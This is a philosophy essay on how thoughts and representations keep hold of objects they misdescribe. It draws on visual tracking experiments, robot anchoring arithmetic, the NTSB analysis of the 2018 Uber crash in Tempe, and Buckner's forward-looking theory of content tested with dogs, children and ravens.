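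Unnsteinsson illustrates the opposite mistake by adapting Kripke's case of Peter, who has heard of Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the statesman and doesn't realize they are the same man. During the interval of a concert, Peter meets Paderewski, takes him for the statesman, and says "Paderewski is a great pianist", meaning the musician he has just heard. He intends to refer to the pianist and also intends not to refer to the man in front of him, who is the pianist.

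Unnsteinsson declines to say whom these speakers refer to. He thinks referring works as it should only when the speaker has no such false belief about the object. He also thinks we can explain what a confused speaker does by describing the confusion and how it departs from that ideal. As evidence, he points out that people correct confused speakers even when what the speakers say is true. Rose may be right that Bill wore a different shirt yesterday, but if she says so because she saw Biff, a friend can tell her that she is mixing them up.

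His theory covers speech, not thought, and in thought the two kinds of confusion seem to need different treatment. Both of Peter's records come from Paderewski, so on Evans's account both are about him, and Peter's mistake is to keep them separate. A record that draws equally on Bill and Biff has no single dominant source, so it isn't a misdescription of Bill. Nor is it empty like "Vulcan", because everything in it came from a real person. It is best to accept that nothing determines which twin the whole record is about, though a particular memory in it may still be of one of them.

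James reached a similar verdict about a smaller confusion, in which he picks up a friend's umbrella when he means to take his own. He operates on one umbrella while his idea more closely resembles the other. He says that he knows neither and is mistaking both.

### Success by luck

James's mistake may do him no harm, since the friend's umbrella will keep him just as dry. This matters for success semantics, a theory on which a belief's content depends on when actions based on it succeed. Frank Ramsey suggested the idea in *Facts and Propositions* (1927). If a chicken avoids a kind of caterpillar, and avoiding it is useful exactly when the caterpillars are poisonous, we can say the chicken believes they are poisonous. Jamie Whyte developed the idea in *Success Semantics* (1990), arguing that a belief is true under the condition that guarantees the success of the actions it would cause, whatever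 desire it combines with.

The theory also applies to failures, unlike Devitt's argument about getting what one expects. If a woman reaches for a glass of water, thinking it is a martini, she doesn't get what she wants. She would have been guaranteed to get it if that glass had held a martini, so her belief was about that glass, and it was false.

One lucky success does not make a belief true on this theory either. James stays dry by acting on his belief that the umbrella is his, but the same belief would have made him fail if he had wanted to avoid taking his friend's property. The belief would guarantee success for every desire it might serve only if the umbrella were his.

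Some kinds of luck are harder for the theory to handle. Suppose that James looks at his friend's umbrella and judges that it is his own. While he is putting on his coat, someone swaps it with his umbrella, so he picks up his own. He gets everything he could have wanted from the action, although his judgement about the umbrella he looked at was false. If the condition for success is that the umbrella he picks up is his, the theory implies that his judgement was true.

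Whyte can reply that the guarantee assumes that James's other beliefs are true, including his belief that he picked up the umbrella he had looked at. That belief was false, so the success was only luck. This seems right, but the reply depends on which umbrella he had looked at, and we still need to explain how his thought stayed connected to that umbrella while he put on his coat. The success of the action can't explain this, because he acted on the other umbrella. The explanation requires tracking, which keeps a vehicle linked to the same object over time.

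The table compares the four versions on the four outcomes that Donnellan's examples distinguished. It assumes that James, Husserl and Cummins are allowed to use the contact that their versions turned out to need.

| Outcome | James | Husserl | Cummins | Evans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate reference | The thought leads to a thing and agrees with it | The ball in view fulfils the anticipations that share an X | The content matches the target | The information is true of its dominant source |
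| Misdescription | The thought leads to a thing but does not agree with it | The ball in view disappoints some anticipations, and the thinker corrects her description of the same X | The content does not match the target | The information is partly or mostly false of its dominant source |
| Wrong fit | The thought agrees better with a thing it does not lead to | A ball elsewhere would have fulfilled the anticipations | The content matches something other than the target | The information is truer of something that did not supply it |
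| No referent | Nothing at the end of the search could count as the object | There is an X, but no actual object | The component has a job, but there is nothing for it to represent | The information has no source of a suitable kind |

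## How tracking keeps hold of a misdescribed object

If James had kept his eyes on the umbrella while he put on his coat, his visual system could have kept his thought linked to it. *Visual indexes, preconceptual objects, and situated vision* (Pylyshyn, 2001) proposes a mechanism for such links, which Pylyshyn and his colleagues had studied in experiments for more than a decade. Robot engineers have had to solve the same problem, and their solutions let us calculate when a false expectation breaks a link.

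### Visual indexes

Suppose someone studying a drawing of a cube notices that one of its corners is a right angle. She has to add this to her entry for that corner. If she could find the entry only by description, she would need a description that fits only this corner, such as "the corner at the top left". But the entry might be incomplete, or out of date because the drawing has moved. Pylyshyn argues that she needs the entry for the very thing on which she noticed the new property, whatever she has recorded about it so far.

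A visual index would give her that. It is a link between an item in the visual system and one thing in view, and it works like the word "that". Early vision groups features into clusters, which usually correspond to separate things in the scene. A new cluster tends to attract one of four or five available indexes, which then stays with it as it moves. The viewer can use the index to check the thing's colour, look towards it or point at it.

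Whether a thing attracts an index depends on its properties, since nobody could index a white dot on white paper. But the visual system doesn't need to store those properties to keep the index on the thing. Pylyshyn mentions a simple rule that would be enough: two successive clusters count as the same if most of the points in the first are still there in the second. A circuit that followed this rule would keep an index on a moving red square even if the square turned blue.

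Pylyshyn concludes that an index can't misrepresent its object. To misperceive a thing is to perceive it as something it isn't, and an index doesn't present its object as anything. The index connects the viewer to the object, and whatever the viewer believes about the object, true or false, is part of the sense.

A search experiment by Pylyshyn and Jacquelyn Burkell suggests that people do select things in this way. Eleven Xs appeared on a screen, and a second later three to five more joined them. A tenth of a second after that, every X lost one of its strokes and the other stroke turned red or green. Subjects had to find a line with a particular colour and slant. Such a search is usually slow when some of the other lines share the target's colour and others share its slant, as they did on the full screen. But the rate at which search time grew with the number of lines depended only on the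 late arrivals. Spreading the late arrivals further apart did not slow the search, so subjects seem to have gone straight to them without scanning. According to Pylyshyn, the late arrivals attracted indexes by appearing suddenly, so subjects did not need a description to find them again.

### Following several things at once

An index also has to stay with its object over time. Pylyshyn and Storm (1988), in *Tracking multiple independent targets*, tested this with seven students, who watched ten identical plus signs. Between one and five of the signs flashed for ten seconds to mark them as targets. After the flashing stopped, all ten moved unpredictably for 7 to 15 seconds while the students kept their eyes on the centre of the screen. Occasionally a solid square briefly replaced one of the signs, and the students had to press a key if that sign was a target. They missed 9.3% of the squares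 on targets and wrongly responded to 4.9% of those on other signs. Even with five targets, they responded to 85.6% of the squares on targets.

A target looked exactly like the other signs, so no description of its appearance could have picked it out, but its location could have. A person might move her attention from target to target, store each one's position, and on the next round look for whatever is nearest to that position. Pylyshyn and Storm designed a second experiment in which this strategy would fail. There were now four targets among eight signs, the signs moved faster, and each target always had another sign within 1.5 degrees of visual angle, less than a thumb's width at arm's length.

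Pylyshyn and Storm then simulated the strategy on the movements that the subjects had seen. The strategy took the nearest sign each time, so it often continued with the wrong one. Even at the fastest speed of attention reported in the literature, its accuracy was below 8%, or below 20% if it also extrapolated each target's motion. On the assumptions most favourable to the strategy, they put the upper limit at about 40%. The eleven subjects, by contrast, correctly identified 87.1% of the flashes on targets.

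People may still use location to track targets. Pylyshyn concedes that the visual system might encode the locations of all the targets at once, or that four separate beams of attention might each follow one. Attention may also jump between targets without crossing the space between them, in which case even a single beam could do better than the simulation did. For a theory of misdescription, it matters little which of these is right, because on all of them a person stays with a target by following its path, and can do so without relying on its colour or shape.

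Experiments with changing objects offer evidence that people can keep track of an object they are wrong about. Pylyshyn reports some experiments, unpublished at the time, in which an object changed colour or shape while it was behind a screen or while the display was briefly blank. People tracking the object did not notice the change and could not report it. He gives no figures, so we can't tell how often this happened. People who missed a change did not necessarily believe that the object had kept its old colour or shape, but anyone who did believe this would have had a false belief about an object she was successfully tracking.

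The visual system tracks objects as if they can pass behind other things but don't go out of existence and return. A person doesn't have to believe this presupposition for it to affect which objects she can follow. Brian Scholl and Pylyshyn found that people can follow an object that disappears gradually from one edge, as if it were passing behind something, and reappears in the same way. They do much worse if the object vanishes and returns suddenly at those same times and places, or if it shrinks to a point and grows again.

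### Tracking a thing and thinking about it

Raftopoulos and Müller (2002), in *Deictic Codes, Demonstratives, and Reference*, use these findings in a theory of reference. They want to avoid the regress that Bickhard found in encodings, where each representation gets its content from another and none is connected to the world. To do this, they distinguish individuating a thing, which means treating it as a separate, lasting object, from identifying it as, say, a house. The visual system individuates a thing by opening an "object file" for it and keeps the file linked to it by following its path through space and time. Colour, shape and kind are added later. When someone says "that is beautiful", the word "that" refers to the thing she has an open file for, even if she has mistaken a film set for a house.

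An experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Anne Treisman and Brian Gibbs, which Pylyshyn also describes, supports the idea that information about an object moves with it. A letter appeared briefly in a box, and the box then moved. Seeing a letter affects how people respond to letters they see soon afterwards, and this effect moved with the box rather than staying where the letter had appeared.

But a person can follow a thing without thinking of it as a thing of a certain kind. The subjects tracked the plus signs very well, though these were only patches of light, made by points on a monitor that lit up one after another. Pylyshyn calls the things that indexes pick out "proto-objects", and he counts a series of positions as a single visual object if early vision treats it as one. An index therefore doesn't determine whether a person is thinking of a patch of light, a surface or a solid body, but her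 anticipations can help to determine this. A child who expects to find a back when she turns a thing round takes it for a solid body, and she can be wrong about this even while she follows the thing perfectly.

Indexes also allow a kind of mistake that isn't a misdescription. In Pylyshyn and Storm's second experiment, subjects took a distractor for a target on 12.5% of the trials on which a distractor flashed. Some of these responses may have been guesses. But suppose a subject's index slipped from a target to the sign next to it. The index is now linked to that sign and doesn't misrepresent it. The subject is mistaken because she takes the sign to be the one that flashed at the start, which requires a memory as well as an index.

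She needs memory even more when the thing goes out of view, because according to Pylyshyn the index then ceases to exist. Raftopoulos and Müller discuss an example from the philosopher Brian Loar. Smith and Jones see the same man on the train every morning. One evening they are talking about him while a man is being interviewed on television, and neither realizes it is the same man. Smith looks at the screen and says "he is a stockbroker". Jones thinks Smith means the man on the train, so he has the right man in mind but has still misunderstood Smith.

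Raftopoulos and Müller say that Jones has two files for one man and has put the new information in the wrong one. If he had followed the man from the train to the television studio, he would have had a single file. This is true, but people seldom follow one another continuously. To keep one file for someone they see only now and then, they must be able to resume contact after a gap, and following a continuous path can't help them do that.

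### Anchoring a robot's symbols

Robots also need to resume contact with objects. The roboticists Silvia Coradeschi and Alessandro Saffiotti named the problem of creating and maintaining a link between a symbol in a robot's plans and the sensor data from one physical object "anchoring". In their account, an anchor consists of the symbol, the latest sensor data, and a running estimate of the object's properties. The robot uses the estimate to predict how the object will look and where it will be.

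Suppose a hospital's delivery robot has to fetch a trolley that its instructions call trolley-7 and describe as blue and standing by the lift. The robot searches for sensor data that match the description. When it finds some, it creates an anchor and starts tracking the trolley. Each time it looks, it compares its prediction with what it detects and updates its estimate. If a porter pushes the trolley behind a pillar, the robot has to reacquire it, which means using the estimate to decide which of the things that later come into view is trolley-7.

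A false description matters less while the robot is in continuous contact with an object than before contact begins or after a long break. If trolley-7 is actually green, the robot may never find it, or may anchor the symbol to a nearby blue trolley. If the robot is already tracking the right trolley, it can follow it by position alone and correct the colour. When the robot loses the trolley and has to reacquire it, the description matters more the longer the gap. After half a second behind a pillar, the trolley could be in only a few places, but after an hour the robot has little to go on apart from its description.

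### When an error breaks the link

We can work out how large an error the link will survive. Suppose the robot is tracking trolley-7 along a corridor and predicts that it will be 10 metres from the lift. The robot has to decide whether a new reading comes from this trolley or from something else. A common method is to calculate

d² = (z − ẑ)² / S

where z is the measured position, ẑ is the predicted position and S is the variance of the prediction error. The variance reflects uncertainty both about how the trolley will move and about the sensor. Let it be 1 square metre, and let the robot accept a reading if d² is no more than 6.63. If prediction errors follow a normal distribution, the right trolley will exceed this threshold only 1% of the time.

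| Reading | Where it comes from | Score (d²) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | Trolley-7 | 4 | The robot accepts the reading and corrects its estimate |
| 13 m | Trolley-7 | 9 | The robot rejects the reading and loses the trolley |
| 10.5 m | Another trolley | 0.25 | The robot accepts the reading and follows the wrong trolley |

In the first row, the robot is wrong by 2 metres, but its record stays linked to trolley-7 and becomes more accurate. If the prediction and the sensor are equally uncertain, the best new estimate is halfway between them, at 11 metres. The robot's false anticipation was still about the trolley, and the robot can use the prediction error to correct it.

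In the second row, the trolley is in plain view, but the robot ignores it because the error is too large. The robot may still accept a later reading, because its uncertainty grows while it has no reading to rely on. If the variance has reached 1.5 by the next look and the trolley is still 3 metres from where the robot expects it, the score is 6 and the robot accepts the reading. However, the robot will now accept anything within about 3.2 metres of its prediction, up from about 2.6, so it is also more likely to accept a reading from something else.

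The third row is the most important for a theory of reference. Suppose that trolley-7 is at 12 metres and another trolley is at 10.5. Both readings pass the test, and a robot that picks the better fit picks the wrong trolley, even if its arithmetic is correct. If it knows that exactly one of the readings comes from trolley-7 and has no other evidence, it should give the wrong trolley a probability of about 87%. The same kind of wrong fit occurred with the man with the umbrella, where the description suited a man out of view. The robot's record fits the trolley at 10.5 metres better, but until the robot accepts that reading, everything in the record has come from trolley-7.

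The record does not stay linked to trolley-7 forever, though. If each new reading counts for half of the estimate, after three readings from the wrong trolley only an eighth of the estimated position depends on anything earlier. The wrong trolley has become what Evans would call the dominant source of that estimate. But a list of the medicines on board, which the robot recorded before the switch, still comes entirely from trolley-7, so the robot has a mixed record, like the one that merged the twins Bill and Biff.

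Including colour in the score helps prevent this if the robot has recorded the colour correctly. The scores for the two independent measurements are added together, and the threshold that the right trolley exceeds 1% of the time rises to 9.21. Suppose instead that the robot has recorded trolley-7 as blue when it is green, and the mismatch adds 6 to the score. At 12 metres, trolley-7 now scores 10, and the robot loses a trolley it would have kept by position alone. If the other trolley is blue, the robot is even more likely to follow it. The more a tracker relies on a description to decide which readings belong together, the less it can tolerate mistakes in that description.

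### Reference maintenance

A tourist using a paper map connects it to the town herself, for example by noticing that a street has a new name or that she is holding the map upside down. An autonomous robot has to connect its own records to the things they are about, and keep them connected as those things move, its sensors drift and its surroundings change. We can call this continuing work reference maintenance.

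Much of the work of tracking an object concerns other things, such as the tracker's own position. Suppose the robot measures how far it has travelled by counting the turns of its wheels, which have worn down by 1%. After it has driven 200 metres towards a parked trolley, its estimate of its own position is off by 2 metres, so the trolley appears 2 metres from where the robot expects it and scores 4. After 300 metres, the score is 9, and the robot loses track of the trolley, even though it hasn't moved. The robot could prevent this by using a fire door it passes on the way to correct its estimate of its own position, without changing its record of the trolley.

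But the check works only if the robot is right about which fire door it has passed. Its link to the trolley therefore depends on its link to the door, which must also be maintained. Links to objects further from the sensor tend to depend on more of these conditions. A voltage in the sensor can indicate that something has reflected light even if the robot is lost, but it can indicate the position of trolley-7 only if the wheels are working properly, the map is accurate and the robot has identified the fire door correctly.

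### The crash in Tempe

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows what can happen when a machine keeps detecting an object but stops using what it has learned about it. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test vehicle that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the system's data to reconstruct how it had classified her.

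| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Earlier positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | None, as this is the first detection |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | Not available |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Not available |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car | In use |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and the left lane | Not available after each switch |
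| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Not available |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | In use |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way | Not available |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way | Not available |

According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system predicted where an object would go by combining the object's earlier positions with a goal typical of its category, such as driving along a lane in the direction of traffic. Whenever the category changed, the system stopped using the earlier positions. Unknown objects, which it classified as "other", had no goal, so it treated them as stationary. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross in the middle of a block, but only from her observed movement and only if it continued to classify her as a pedestrian. It never classified her as one, because its design did not account for people who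 cross outside a crosswalk.

The car covered nearly 90 metres from when the system first detected the woman to when it recognized an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact. During that time, the system detected her at a series of positions leading across the road. It could have predicted her path across the road from those positions alone, however it classified her.

The NTSB states that the system kept tracking the woman until the crash. The system's predictions were therefore about her, and they were false. If they had been about whatever fitted them, they would have been about some vehicle or bicycle travelling along the left lane, or about nothing, and the system would not have been wrong about the woman. But tracking here meant only that the system kept detecting her and assigning her a path. Each time it revised its description of her, it discarded the record of her movement, which it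 needed to correct the prediction. People in Pylyshyn's experiments did almost the reverse, following an object without noticing that its features had changed.

The failed predictions were due to the goal the system assigned to bicycles as well as the loss of earlier positions. From 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the classification stayed at "bicycle", so the system had up to a second of earlier positions to work with, but it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane.

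The crash also had causes other than the predictions. The operator, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was streaming a television show on her phone and looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber had also deactivated the car's original automatic braking, and its own system delayed braking for a second after detecting the emergency. The NTSB lists Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

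Uber later changed the system to keep using an object's earlier positions when its classification changes. The company ran the sensor data from the crash through software from September 2018 that included this change. Uber reported that the new software classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross the car's path, and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. This was Uber's own simulation, and the software included other improvements. Because the software also classified her correctly, we can't tell from this result how well the system would have done if it had kept her earlier positions but still classified her as a bicycle.

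## What correction shows about what was represented

After the Tempe crash, Uber's engineers decided what the software had got wrong and changed it. An animal has to learn from its own failures. A dog that stalks a plastic duck, for example, has to discover that something was wrong, and it may then change what it takes for a duck. In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner (2022) argues that the direction of such changes determines what the representation was about before it changed. He developed this theory in response to a problem for Fred Dretske, who had looked to the animal's past to explain what its representations were about.

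### Dretske's dilemma

Dretske wanted to explain how a state inside an animal could control behaviour because of what it indicates. Suppose a bird sometimes pecks when it is in state N, which tends to occur when a fly is nearby. The pecks often bring food, so the bird learns to peck whenever it is in N. According to Dretske, N thereby acquires the function of indicating flies. If a shadow later puts the bird in N, the bird pecks, and N has misrepresented the shadow as a fly. The shadow triggered this peck, but N leads to pecking because of its earlier connection with flies.

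As Buckner reads him, Dretske wavered over how reliable N must be while the bird is learning. On the strict version, there is always a fly when N occurs:

P(fly | N) = 1

N then represents whatever it was perfectly correlated with during learning. But this means N can't be wrong until learning is over and the bird enters a different environment. Real animals make mistakes while they learn, and human experts continue to improve for decades, so there is no error-free learning period to look back on.

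On the looser version, the probability can be less than 1, and the bird can make mistakes from the start. But N is then correlated with too many things. Suppose of the first hundred times N occurs, there is a small dark moving speck every time, something edible 90 times, a fly 85 times and a housefly 60 times. All of these make food more likely, so all of them helped the bird learn to peck. If we choose the strongest correlation, N represents specks, and the bird has never made a mistake. If we choose flies, it has made 15, but the correlations give us no reason to choose flies. Dretske saw that without a definite function we can excuse any error by changing what the state was supposed to indicate.

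### Where correction leads

Buckner uses the direction of learning to choose between the candidates. Suppose a representation N currently responds to a configuration of features F in an environment E. Its forward-looking content is the property F+ that N is systematically likely to become better at indicating in E through properly functioning error-correction learning, if N is revised at all. The definition includes "if N is revised at all" because the animal might die before learning anything more.

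Buckner treats F as the representation's mode of presentation, which is roughly its sense, and F+ as what it refers to. A representation can therefore refer even when its sense is mistaken. On the description theory, N would refer to whatever fits F. On Buckner's theory, N can refer to F+ even if F fits many things outside F+ and fails to fit many things inside it, provided that correction would bring F and F+ closer together.

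He illustrates the process with Mark Gluck and Catherine Myers's model of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. The model is a network that receives features from all the senses and predicts what it will receive next. It then compares the prediction with the actual input and adjusts its connections to make similar errors less likely. Information passes through a middle layer with fewer units than the input, so the network can't memorize every pattern. It has to separate patterns that lead to different outcomes and merge those that lead to the same one.

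Buckner finds both processes in William James's psychology. James could hardly tell claret from Burgundy at first, but he learned to notice slight differences in taste because they helped him predict the labels. He also doubted that we would distinguish cold from wet if all cold things were wet and all wet things were cold.

A network that learns in this way tends to settle on clusters of features that reliably occur together. In a simple animal's environment, these clusters usually correspond to natural kinds, such as ducks. Once a representation is close enough to one of these clusters, changes that bring it closer reduce prediction error and tend to last, while changes that move it away cause more errors and so further changes.

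A much simpler learning rule shows the pattern. Suppose a young dog's duck representation responds to a duck's shape with a weight of 0.8 and to quacking with a weight of 0.2. The strength of the dog's expectation that a thing will fly up when approached is the sum of the weights of the cues present. The outcome is 1 if the thing flies up and 0 if it doesn't. After each approach, the weight of every cue that was present changes by a quarter of the prediction error (the outcome minus the expectation). In this simplified example, ducks always quack and fly up, and decoys never do either.

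| Encounter | Expectation of flight | Outcome | New weight of shape | New weight of quacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy | 0.80 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Duck | 0.80 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Decoy | 0.65 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Duck | 0.74 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.32 |

If the dog keeps meeting both ducks and decoys, the weight of shape approaches 0 and the weight of quacking approaches 1. On Buckner's theory, the dog was already representing ducks when shape counted for four times as much as quacking, so it was wrong about the first decoy.

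Buckner argues that the animal doesn't use F+ to calculate the error. The dog compares the flight it expected with what it now perceives, much as Bickhard's system compares an anticipated state with the state it reaches. This is his reply to the objection that the account is circular because an error is a failure to indicate F+, and F+ is defined by where the correction of errors leads. It is also his reply to the objection that future revisions would have to affect the error signal now. The account would be circular if a teacher had to tell the dog each time whether there was a duck, because we would then have to explain how the teacher's thoughts came to be about ducks, so Buckner sets aside networks that learn from labelled examples.

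Only revisions that reduce error and remain stable help to determine the content, and which revisions those are depends on the environment. So a change does not count as correct simply because the animal made it. A dog that reacted to a decoy by ignoring quacking, for example, would make more errors and have to change again.

These replies explain how an animal can correct itself without knowing where it is heading, but they don't completely settle what the end point is. With the final weights in the example, the dog's representation indicates things that quack just as well as it indicates ducks, because in that environment they are the same things. A hunter with a duck call could separate the two, but some other feature would still always go with ducks. Buckner has to say that the end point is the kind of thing that makes the features occur together, rather than the cluster of features itself.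 We needed the same assumption to say that the robot's state is about the door rather than the pattern in its readings.

### The tiger and the pellet

When Buckner's three-year-old daughter saw a tiger at the zoo, she said, "Look at the big kitty!" She had never been better at telling cats from tigers, so we can't show that she made a mistake by comparing her remark with an earlier period when she got it right. If "kitty" covered cats, tigers and lions for her, then she made no mistake, and we can't explain her remark by saying that the tiger looked like a cat to her. Buckner answers that her representation already refers to cats because she will almost certainly learn to distinguish them from tigers, as other children do.

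Her remark was still about a tiger. If it were about whatever "kitty" refers to, she would have been talking about cats, and there was no cat in the enclosure. She was talking about the tiger because she was looking at it, and she was wrong because it did not belong to the kind that her representation was coming to pick out. Buckner's theory explains the mistake, but her reference to the tiger depends on perceptual contact.

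The theory gives a different answer for a frog that snaps at small metal pellets. Fodor pointed out that people sometimes swat at things that only look like flies but can learn from the mistake, whereas frogs "are prepared to go on going for bee-bees forever". If this is true of frogs, no correction would make the frog's state better at indicating flies, so the state has no forward-looking content. Buckner allows that the state may have a simpler kind of content that comes from natural selection.

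In *What does it mean to represent?*, Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022) set a weaker requirement, that a system be able to recognize its own errors. Someone who mistakes a rope for a snake assumes that it could move and bite, and can find out that it can't. By contrast, a simple network that classifies faces by age might label a young person with painted wrinkles "old". For the network this is not a mistake, because it only responded to wrinkles, and the wrinkles are there.

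They also simulate a circuit that infers whether something is salt. One type of error unit becomes active when an expected property, such as a salty taste, is missing, and another when one that shouldn't be there is present. Both help to switch off the inference, but that alone would not make the next white powder less likely to trigger it. Buckner also requires a tendency to make the mistake less often in future.

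Buckner's extra requirement is useful because the dog learns from a failed expectation only that something was wrong, while the way it changes its cues afterwards helps us decide whether it was representing ducks or anything duck-shaped. But the requirement seems too strong a condition for being wrong at all. A man with severe hippocampal damage might recognize each decoy as a decoy when he picks it up and then forget the episode. He would never improve, but each time he would have mistaken a piece of plastic for a duck. Buckner can say that properly functioning learning would have improved the man's representation, in which case the content depends on what counts as proper functioning.

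### Ravens and the peephole

Buckner thinks his theory can help settle a dispute about what animals know about other minds. In one experiment, a low-ranking chimpanzee preferred food that a barrier hid from a dominant rival. She may have represented what the rival could see, or she may have represented only the rival's line of gaze (the line from its eyes to the nearest solid object) and avoided the food it reached. In Buckner's terms, the line of gaze is F and seeing is the candidate for F+. If an animal represents seeing, it should be able to learn new signs of seeing that don't involve gaze.

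*Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* (Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner, 2016) tested this on ravens, which hide food and steal from one another. Each bird hid food in one of two adjoining rooms under three conditions.

| Condition | Windows between the rooms | Peephole | In the other room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | Open | Closed | Ravens that the bird could see and hear |
| Non-observed | Covered | Closed | Ravens that the bird could only hear |
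| Peephole | Covered | Open | Recorded raven sounds, but no raven |

Before the peephole trials, each raven learned to look through the hole while an experimenter buried cheese in the other room, and then go in and find it. Ten ravens started, but one seemed afraid of the peepholes and dropped out. None of the others had hidden food near an open peephole before the test. According to *An avian perspective on simulating other minds*, the design adapts a proposal by the psychologist Cecilia Heyes. She suggested letting chimpanzees try on clear and opaque goggles that they could tell apart only by colour, and then seeing how they behaved towards others wearing them.

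The ravens finished hiding their food more quickly in the peephole condition than in the non-observed condition (P = 0.012), and returned less often to improve their hiding places (P = 0.024). The sounds alone can't easily explain these differences, because the birds also heard ravens in the non-observed condition. They also weren't just nervous about the peephole, since they still went back to look at their hiding places without touching them.

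Bugnyar and colleagues found no significant difference between the peephole and observed conditions, but this is weaker evidence. For the time taken to hide food, the difference was close to the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.08), and a study of nine birds can easily miss a real difference. Birds in the peephole condition behaved differently from birds that were only within earshot of others, but may not have behaved exactly as if another raven were watching.

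Buckner argues that the ravens discovered they could steal food they saw through a peephole, just as they could steal food they saw in the open. On his account, they then merged the two situations and applied what they knew about being watched in the open to the peephole as well. He concludes that they had represented seeing all along, even when gaze was the only sign of it they knew.

The results count against the view that ravens respond only to gaze. They provide less support for the claim that future correction is what gives a representation its content. A follower of Dretske could also say that ravens represent seeing, on the grounds that guarding food had helped in the past because other ravens could see it. She would expect the same behaviour at the peephole, so the experiment does not help to decide between her explanation of that content and Buckner's.

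It also showed a limit to what the ravens had learned. A single peephole shows only part of the room, so a bird could protect its food by hiding it out of view. On average, the birds hid 2.78 items out of view and 1.78 in view, which was not a significant preference. On Buckner's theory, they could still have represented seeing, provided that they would learn to use the blind area after losing food hidden in view. Each bird had only two peephole trials, so it had little chance to learn this. A longer experiment could test his theory more directly by letting the birds make this mistake repeatedly and recording what they changed, much as one might retrain an artificial system to find out what its state tracks.

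Buckner reports that a similar experiment with chimpanzees, using box colour as the new cue, had a similar outcome. He acknowledges that some sceptics remain unconvinced.

### Two end points and a change of environment

A child's representation might lie halfway between cats and tigers, so that correction is equally likely to lead to either. Buckner thinks such a representation would probably split in two. He welcomes these cases as questions for further research and suggests that a child might have such a representation at age three but not at five.

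His definition implies that the representation has no definite forward-looking content before the split, because there is no single property it is systematically likely to become better at indicating. This seems acceptable, and it is similar to our verdict about a record that draws equally on two identical twins. The child has still said something about the animal in front of her, but it may not be settled whether what she said was false. There will also be cases between an even chance and near certainty, and the definition doesn't specify how likely an end point must be.

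A change of environment causes more trouble. Suppose Oscar, who has drunk H2O all his life, wakes up on Twin Earth in 1750. From now on, only XYZ can confirm or correct his expectations about what he drinks. If E is his new environment, F+ is XYZ, and he is right to call the liquid by his bed "water". According to Putnam, he is wrong. It also seems odd that moving him while he slept could correct a mistake before he opened his eyes.

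Buckner could say that E is still Earth, but he would then have to explain why. In *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, Hundertmark (2023) raises a general version of this problem against Timothy Schroeder and Bence Nanay, who base content on what a system is disposed to do, not on its history. Schroeder, for example, requires the system to be disposed to change a representation that doesn't match the world. If this disposition depends on the system's actual circumstances, blindfolding the system deprives its visual representations of content, because it can no longer correct them. If the disposition depends on what the system would do under standard conditions, something must determine which conditions are standard, and Hundertmark argues that the most plausible answer is the system's history.

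The problem arises twice in Buckner's definition, which refers to an environment and to learning that functions properly. Bickhard's account of function might help with the second, since it depends on what keeps a system going now, but it would not explain why Oscar's environment on his first morning is Earth.

According to Dan Ryder's theory, as Buckner describes it, a type of nerve cell in the cortex can find properties that are correlated with one another by adjusting its inputs and outputs until they balance. The cell's function, and therefore its content, depends on the source of the correlations it balanced in the past. For Oscar, that source was H2O. The theory explains why he is wrong on his first morning, and it allows his representation to have content even if he never learns anything again.

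Buckner objects that past correlations alone can explain how the cell reached its balance, which brings back the problem of choosing between flies and specks. He also thinks a theory of content should help predict what an animal will do when it discovers a mistake, as well as explain how the animal came to be as it is.

The two approaches could be combined. An animal's history could determine which environment counts and which properties are candidates, while how the animal would probably correct its errors determines which candidate it represents. The bird's history would provide specks, prey and flies as candidates. If the bird would stop pecking at inedible specks but continue to peck at beetles, its state represents prey. The combined theory would no longer be purely forward-looking, but it would give Buckner a reason to reject XYZ without facing Dretske's dilemma again.

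### Errors that nobody can correct

A child who mistakes a fox for a cat on a dark night may never see it again, and so may never discover her mistake. Buckner can still count this as a mistake because his theory concerns the representation, not each use of it. Her cat representation would improve if she had better evidence about foxes, so she was wrong that night too. Similarly, a rabbit that runs from every rustle never learns that most are harmless, but Buckner considers how its representation would change if it stayed to look.

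The difficult case is a creature that could not get better at telling things apart, no matter what evidence it had. Buckner attributes to it only content that its best possible discriminations would support. On his view, if it could never learn to tell ducks from decoys, its state does not represent ducks. He defends this limit on practical grounds, because without it scientists could not use an animal's response to its mistakes to settle what it represents.

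Mendelovici (2016) argues that a theory should allow for reliable misrepresentation, which is always getting things wrong in the same way. Her argument is against theories on which a state represents what it tracks, including those that appeal to biological function. A similar objection applies to Buckner's restriction. If a species could never detect that all its members were wrong about something, his theory implies that they were not wrong about it and merely had a less ambitious content. The restriction makes claims about content easier to test, but being unable to discover an error is a poor reason to think there wasn't one.

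Buckner has a better reply when the obstacle is a lack of evidence or equipment. Nobody in 1750 could have distinguished H2O from XYZ, but people were capable of learning to, and later chemists did. The philosopher Richard Boyd makes this sort of progress part of his account of reference. In the version in *Boyd's pragmatist theory of reference, maybe* (2018), a term refers to a kind if and only if there are causal mechanisms that tend, over time, to make what people say with the term approximately true of that kind. On this account, people in 1750 were talking about H2O because their ways of investigating the world tended to make what they said about water fit H2O better.

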